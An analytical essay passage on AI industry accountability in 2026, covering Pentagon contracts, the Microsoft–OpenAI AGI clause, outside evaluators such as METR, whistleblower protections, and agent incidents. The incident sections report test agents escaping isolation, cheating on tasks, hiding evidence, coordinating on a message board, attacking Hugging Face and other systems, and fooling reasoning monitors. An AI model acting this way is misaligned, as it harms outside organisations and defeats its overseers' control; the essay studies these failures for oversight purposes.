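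Maven is strong evidence that the Pentagon could find another supplier, but weaker evidence that Google's refusal changed nothing. Nobody knows how quickly Maven would have grown with Google's engineers, or whether their software would have made fewer mistakes. The protest may also have encouraged the Pentagon, which was already working on AI ethics, to adopt ethical principles for AI in 2020, though these didn't stop Maven.

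### When a refusal changes the outcome

The number of capable rivals matters most. Suppose each rival has a 50% chance of accepting the customer's terms, whatever the others do. One refusal leaves the customer without a supplier 50% of the time if there is one rival, 12.5% of the time if there are three, and 0.4% of the time if there are eight. Counting all eight of the Pentagon's suppliers overstates its choice, since several mainly provide chips or computing services. For a leading general-purpose model, its main alternatives to Anthropic were OpenAI, Google and xAI.

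Rivals influence each other's decisions. A public refusal can make it easier for another company to refuse, because its own staff and customers will ask why it hasn't done the same. The government's treatment of Anthropic probably had the opposite effect, because it showed how much a company could lose by refusing.

If rivals set the same limit, the customer can't escape it by switching. OpenAI says several leading developers generally share its red lines, so they might have been able to hold out together. But according to Albergotti, some OpenAI employees thought their company should supply the military so that Grok wouldn't gain an advantage. Each company can reason that its own model is safer than the one the customer would otherwise buy. If they all reason this way, they all accept the customer's terms, much as both companies in the earlier game end up racing. A joint refusal might solve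 this, but competitors who agree to turn away a customer risk violating antitrust law. OpenAI tried a legally safer approach by asking the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

The employees' argument could still be right in a particular case. If the replacement model makes more mistakes identifying targets, a refusal could leave civilians worse off. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says soldiers like the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find Grok faster than both. He has an obvious interest in the switch looking good, and a faster model isn't necessarily more accurate.

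Some people would refuse even if they were sure a rival would step in. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory and knows a keener candidate will take it if he doesn't. Williams thought the chemist's own convictions gave him a reason to decline that a simple comparison of outcomes leaves out. Liguori, who said the military work made her ashamed of working at Google, seems to have felt something similar. Such convictions may justify a person's resignation, or even a company's refusal, but they don't make the customer's use of AI safer.

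A refusal can have the most effect if a law follows, because a law binds every supplier at once. Senator Slotkin's surveillance bill could still become such a law. But a company that refuses only draws attention to the question and can't choose how the government answers it. Trump's June memorandum, which also came after Anthropic's refusal, made it harder for suppliers to keep any control.

Defenders of the Pentagon would say that a supplier shouldn't have this sort of influence. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, compared Anthropic's terms to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". The comparison works fairly well for the limit on surveillance, which was about what the government may do. It works less well for the limit on weapons, which rested partly on Claude's reliability and was in that respect more like Boeing telling its customers how much weight a plane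 can carry.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The Pentagon's struggle to remove Claude shows how hard switching suppliers can be. On 27 February, Hegseth allowed six months for the handover (Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

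On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The process took a little over seven months, about a month longer than Hegseth had allowed.

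Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said Palantir's Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people who knew the work told the BBC that Claude was built into Maven, and that the Pentagon was still using Claude in intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until the week before the announcement (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a Spanish version of the BBC's report). Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved while smaller ones hadn't, or one of the accounts is wrong.

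A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but the magazine found that reworking everything built around the old model was harder. Staff may have written instructions that suit how one model behaves, and other software may require its answers in a certain format. Someone has to test all of this again before soldiers rely on it.

The Pentagon probably needed less than seven months. Officials had some reason to wait, because Judge Lin blocked the broadest orders in March and Trump said in April that a deal with Anthropic was "possible". But the Pentagon also had unusual advantages, including a large budget and three of Anthropic's rivals already under contract. An ordinary company with Claude built into its main product might take longer.

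The delay gave Anthropic limited leverage, because it couldn't switch off the installed model and the military kept using it in the meantime. Difficulty in switching products helps a supplier most when it can withhold its product immediately. In this case, the difficulty mainly caused problems for the Pentagon's engineers.

A future refusal would probably have even less effect, because the Pentagon now uses several models. If staff can already choose between three models for the same task, losing one may delay work by days instead of months. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and using several is sensible because any supplier could fall behind or go out of business.

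### What classified use hides

Most of the public evidence is about what the contracts allow, though a few reports describe how the models behave. It doesn't show whether anyone has asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to do something that Anthropic's limits would have ruled out. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's filters have blocked a military request, or whether Google has loosened its filters at the government's request.

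The lack of reported incidents is very little evidence that OpenAI's filters stop forbidden requests, because the public would also hear nothing if OpenAI had turned them off. Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon uses its AI. If so, even Google's managers may not know whether their model is used for work that Anthropic refused.

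Publishing the full contracts would show what each company promised. To find out whether replacing Claude loosened any restrictions in practice, an inspector with security clearance would have to give the same requests to Claude and its replacements, each set up as the military used it, then search the records for similar requests from real users and see what happened next.

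## How do contracts with partners, evaluators and employees affect safety?

Private contracts are part of the reason outsiders often can't see much of what happens inside an AI company. A company's agreements with its investors, outside evaluators and staff affect who gains if a model turns out to be very capable, and who may tell the public if it is dangerous.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

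Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Their contract came to include an unusual clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board decided the company had reached AGI. Anything more advanced would stay with OpenAI. The clause was partly a safety measure, because it left a non-profit board in control of the most powerful systems.

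It also tied a lot of money to a technical judgment. OpenAI's board could cut off its largest investor by announcing AGI, and Microsoft had good reason to dispute any such announcement. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as a system that could earn early investors about $100 billion in profit. This definition has little to do with danger, since a model could help someone build a weapon long before it could earn that much.

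The companies have since rewritten the terms twice:

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, but an expert panel must verify it | No longer affects the payments |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI | Models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Models and products until 2032, but not exclusively |
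| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap |

Microsoft (2025) explained that under the October terms, OpenAI would spread its payments over a longer period, but would stop owing a share of new revenue once the panel verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20% of it, the share that press reports usually give. If the panel verified AGI two years earlier, OpenAI would save $20 billion, which is a good reason to have a panel check the claim. But declaring AGI would also have hurt OpenAI by ending the contract's limit on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

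In February 2026 the companies described the terms of the AGI clause as unchanged, and on 27 April they announced new ones, according to statements collected by Willison (2026), a software developer. OpenAI's payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the wording quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2026).

The new terms should make testing more honest, because neither company gains or loses these payments when a test shows that a model is more capable than expected. However, such a finding can still be expensive for OpenAI, because its safety framework can require stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has also lost the financial reason to announce high capability that the old clause gave it, so its financial incentives now mostly favour staying quiet.

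Dropping the AGI clause also removed the protection it was supposed to provide. The Decoder reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, whether or not OpenAI's models count as AGI. The full contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft could demand a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had blocked.

OpenAI's payment terms with Microsoft affect the financial pressure to release a model on time. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, so Microsoft bears part of the loss if a model comes out late, and OpenAI loses a little less money by being cautious. But OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That bill doesn't automatically shrink when a release is delayed, which adds to the pressure to sell something.

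The October agreement also ended a ban on Microsoft pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The ban had kept a very rich company out of the race to build AGI, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely.

### What METR could see and publish at Anthropic

In August 2026 the non-profit METR began investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a company's models may improve faster than its staff can check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation and its findings.

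METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

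Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The published estimates are quite uncertain, because different ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outside researchers can debate those figures, but they can't assess the evidence METR relied on most.

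Anthropic doesn't always redact so much. METR had earlier assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks. The later project examined how Anthropic was getting faster, which is what its competitors would most like to know. Companies may therefore redact most on the subject where the public most needs outside evidence.

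METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR could publish this disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic act on it. McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company would soon publish its own analysis and new safety measures.

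Reviews can at least change what a company writes. In May 2026, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version to make the changes its review had anticipated. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Who pays the evaluators, and how long they get

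METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months (METR's *Updates*). Anthropic took in that much revenue roughly every nine hours in the third quarter, so good evaluation would be cheap for the industry. The problem is how to let companies pay an evaluator without letting them punish it for unfavorable findings.

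Refusing payment solves only part of this problem. An evaluator still depends on the company for future access, and the company could replace a harsh evaluator with a more lenient one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body. This would help most if that body also assigned evaluators to companies.

Time limits can weaken an evaluation as much as limits on access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit at first had only two days on site, and eventually got six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

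A short evaluation can still work when the question is narrow. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Getting past a monitor proves that it has a flaw, whereas someone investigating a whole company can't easily tell what they have missed.

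### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports.

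Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the testing of models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture's independence is open to question. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership to bring Claude to its clients, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with.

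By 15 October a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). McCandlish described METR's November report as separate from the September pledge (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)), so the report's terms may differ from those of the new programme.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published their terms in some detail:

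| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own safeguards? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating? |
| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information | The same, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

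Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment. It can't report results about internal models, which is a serious gap because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

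METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI said its agreement with METR on a second project was only preliminary. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies what happens inside models and will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

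Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff who aren't on an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't safely report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

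OpenAI's best defence is that nobody has done this before and no standards exist. It calls the work a first phase, expects to deepen it, and lets assessors ask to speak to more staff. It also gives them material that companies rarely share, such as source code and partly trained models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. That seems right. A second round with wider access would be the best evidence that OpenAI meant the September promise. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't yet settled the details with OpenAI.

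### What an evaluator can do with a bad result

None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a model's release. Transluce comes closest, because it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit, which can halt a release. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access. If the committee ignored a serious warning, there would be a written record, though the public might not see it.

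Rosenbacke and colleagues want the contracts that give evaluators access to include a further clause letting an outsider halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. A concern would first go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step. They compare this to bank supervisors, whose powers range from sending a letter to withdrawing a licence, and who rarely need the strongest.

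Giving evaluators that power might make companies less open with them. A manager might share an early, worrying result with someone who can only write a report, but hide it from someone who can stop the project. Bank supervisors can deal with this because the law lets them demand records. AI evaluators have no such legal right, so a contract that let them stop work would also need to give them strong rights to information. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over its agents' behaviour (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), can seek internal documents through the court without OpenAI's agreement.

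### OpenAI's exit agreements and whistleblower law

Many employees at AI companies receive part of their pay as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

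Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and said the equity at stake was worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Most people would find it hard to give up that much to issue a warning when almost all the benefit would go to others. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former staff from them. That July, Anthropic acknowledged using non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

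Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowing by employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company can't use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

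The law doesn't cover many people who might notice a problem, including contractors and engineers whose work doesn't involve safety incidents. It also doesn't specifically protect someone who talks to a journalist or an embedded evaluator. Companies have promised evaluators access to staff, but those staff have little legal protection when they talk.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) doesn't establish which account is correct. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, the employees evaluators most need to hear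 from may now stay quiet.

### Has dissent changed decisions?

OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms is the clearest case of staff objections changing what a company did. It was an easy concession, since OpenAI didn't have to delay a product or lose a customer. Google made a harder one after a staff protest in 2018, when it gave up its Maven contract, but a protest in 2026 failed to stop its classified deal with the Pentagon.

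In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay, which led to the promises about evaluators, had nearly the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The letter may have contributed, but so may that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the public warnings from researchers who left Anthropic. The staff can claim some credit for making the question of pace public, but there is little sign that their letter delayed a model.

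Staff can have great power over an AI company without using it for safety, especially when their own equity is at stake. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which brought back a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted. The threat was much more effective than a letter whose signers all keep working, which a company can ignore.

Dissent inside a company may also work without anyone outside hearing about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose counting changed decisions, which would reveal some of these cases. They would keep the challengers' names from the public so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it later.

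### When secrecy is justified

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets. A report on a model's security might help someone steal it, and a description of how to get around a filter might help someone build a weapon. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

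This is a good argument for hiding some evidence, but it can't justify OpenAI's old exit agreements, which banned criticism of the company. A confidentiality agreement already protects trade secrets. A ban on criticism also covers opinions that reveal no secrets, such as the view that the company is reckless.

The narrower terms in the agreements of evaluators METR, Apollo and Transluce already deal with much of the problem. The company can remove sensitive evidence, but the evaluator can explain how the omission affects its conclusions, and someone with authority over the company gets the full version. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that a company give a reason for withholding information from the public and state how long it will stay secret. For example, a method for speeding up research may be worth hiding for a year, after which rivals may have found it themselves.

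Companies also worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's programme also includes "cool off periods". These rules protect secrets without restricting what evaluators can conclude, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and long waits between jobs would make the shortage worse.

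Thirteen current and former AI company employees proposed similar terms for staff in their 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, and defended going public with confidential information about risks only if no adequate reporting process existed.

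A company could show that its secrecy is about safety by letting a second evaluator see the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules. For example, Anthropic could show the material it removed from METR's report to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but doesn't sell them. If the institute reached the same conclusions as METR, the public would have more reason to believe those conclusions, and Anthropic wouldn't have to publish how it speeds up its research.

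## Were the 2026 agent incidents failures of technique or of organisation?

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps on its own. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports on what went wrong, so there is better evidence than for most accidents about whether the fault lay in the models or in how people ran the tests.

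### What OpenAI's staff noticed

On 8 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards because it wanted to measure their full abilities. A company has good reason to do this, since a thief or a clever user might also get round the safeguards. But with those safeguards off, safety depended much more on the isolation.

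OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that its staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised | Nobody understood the wider significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
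| 5 July | A server that the agents shared had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found, and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led them to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

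The UN panel found that engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised traffic in May but understood it only in July. OpenAI had two other warnings. By 27 June, responders knew that test agents were communicating through a server in a way nobody had intended, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken the server over. They reacted quickly and told the maker of the software about the flaw. But the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp what the message board meant, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

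OpenAI also discovered its role in the attack partly by luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own network, in an incident unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

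OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause a test and who approves a restart. That suggests these rights weren't clear in June. Under another new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the alert was real.

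### Four Claude incidents and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations' systems while trying to complete fictional hacking exercises.

A contractor called Irregular supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says that neither side knew about the connection. It doesn't say whose job it was to check. It accepts that both companies could have tested the connection beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the records more carefully afterwards.

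Sharing a check between two companies can be worse than giving it to one. In a made-up example, a company that knows it is solely responsible might catch 90% of open connections and miss 10%. If two companies each rely on the other, and each independently catches only 50%, together they miss 25%. Whatever the real rates, the remedy would have been for one named person to try loading a web page from the test machine before each exercise.

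Reading a small random sample of the records afterwards would probably have missed all three incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the incidents involved six of them. Someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The review missed some test runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by the same contractor. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

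The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to assemble its evidence for METR, an outside organisation. METR hadn't yet examined that evidence, so the prospect of outside scrutiny was useful in itself.

Misconfigured tests also let models from Meta and Google reach real companies' systems. Irregular ran some of the tests involved in the incidents at Meta, Google and Anthropic. A contractor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake for all of them. That would be an organisational failure, but it wouldn't explain why one developer is safer than another, which the strong claim is about.

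### The Medicare portal and late disclosure

In June, OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

OpenAI was much faster with Hugging Face, which it contacted on the day it suspected a connection. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report on 30 July.

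A company may need a few days to confirm what its agents did, because a false warning wastes the recipient's time. But victims often can't detect a break-in themselves, and until the developer tells them, they won't know to change their passwords or investigate what the agents saw. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the break-in.

Disclosing an incident can also protect people who weren't its victims. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public announcement and found incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. If OpenAI had understood and announced the unauthorised internet access it saw in late May, other developers might have checked their tests almost two months sooner. Late disclosure could have let similar break-ins continue, though it didn't cause the original ones.

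### The causes side by side

| Type of cause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents cheated, hid evidence and joined an attack that they recognised was outside their task | Models explained away signs that their targets were real, or attacked without checking that they had permission |
| Technical containment | The isolation relied on software with unknown flaws, and tests shared credentials | The test machines had an internet connection that should have been off |
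| Staffing and monitoring | Staff responded to alerts in June and July but let testing continue or restart | Nobody noticed one incident for about seven months |
| Division of responsibility | It was unclear who should pause a test over an agent's behaviour | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular made sure the connection was off |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face heard the same day, but Australia waited for weeks | Three victims were due to hear within days of discovery, but months after some of the attacks |

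The rows of the table overlap. OpenAI's agents cheated partly because their training had rewarded it. In some training tasks the intended tools didn't work, and agents that finished by a forbidden method still earned a reward. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved in the attack.

Staff hadn't fixed the broken tasks or noticed what the agents were learning, which could count as a management failure. But OpenAI says its training runs are too large for staff to guarantee that every task works, and that it is hard to tell a clever shortcut from a cheat. With more funding, staff could repair more tasks without getting better at telling the two apart.

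The test had a similar fault. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, and some of those were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating, so removing such tasks would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat. But impossible tasks don't explain why so many agents cheated rather than giving up.

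### Would a better-aligned model have behaved differently?

The best argument that the incidents were failures of technique is that a well-aligned model wouldn't have attacked anyone, even with an open internet connection and nobody watching. Anthropic's September assessment tests something close to this claim.

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been told they were in a simulation and said they believed it. It withdrew that judgment in September. Its researchers had taken the record of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, edited the evidence the model saw, and restarted it from various points. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence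 was unambiguous.

Anthropic also rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and gave it to newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lapses were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models. It isn't clear how well this carries over to real incidents, because the newer models did harm only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which this time was true.

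A 30% rate of misbehaviour is still far too high, because a model with that rate has about a 97% chance of misbehaving at least once in ten such tests. One of the models in the original incidents stopped when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. But when researchers reran that case, the model usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

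Another incident is harder to blame on a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet in August. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test, though the model was also running without its cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion but makes it harder to separate a model from its surroundings. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. These preliminary results, which are OpenAI's own, suggest that the company already had a technical measure that could have prevented most of the harm, and that its staff had chosen not to use it in tests of raw ability.

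Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that joined the attack might not have prevented the first break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. A hundredth of 700 is seven, and the first break-in needed only a few capable agents. But the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries, so seven might never have got that far.

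### Would a better-run test have prevented the attacks?

Anthropic's four incidents were almost certainly failures of organisation. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models got out through an open connection, so preventing the incidents required no new technique, only for someone to check.

OpenAI's case is less clear. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, or kept testing suspended after 5 July until they understood the message board, the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have happened that month. But they repaired the flaws they had found, and the agents then escaped through another that nobody had known about. A careful company could have made the same repair and had the same result. Stopping the test also wouldn't have removed the agents' tendency to cheat, which could have led to the same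 problem in a later test with a weakness.

In Scientific American, an outside expert named Saxe said that better planning could have limited the breach, although he didn't know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He thinks the main change is that models are now capable enough for a failed test to cause damage outside the company. Some of OpenAI's practices may therefore have been reasonable a year earlier, when models were too weak for a sloppy test to do harm, and become dangerous without anyone changing them.

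Better monitoring would have helped, but perhaps less than the companies hope. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already had such a system before the attack but used it mostly on internal coding work, so extending it to research mainly required a decision. Another alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test in response, and the alert of 27 June didn't lead anyone to do so.

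Monitoring also has technical limits. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its old records, they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as not real. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught the incidents reliably.

Each reading is therefore correct by its own test. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. If an accident needs all three, removing any one prevents it. Calling an incident 60% organisational and 40% technical then makes little sense, because fixing either part could have prevented all of the harm.

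It makes more sense to ask which fix was easier and which will last. Isolating a test machine is far easier than aligning a model, and a company can do it today. But as agents get better at finding flaws, isolation will take more skill to maintain, and good management will need the support of better techniques. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, takes roughly this view. The panel thinks the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

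### Misalignment or misconduct?

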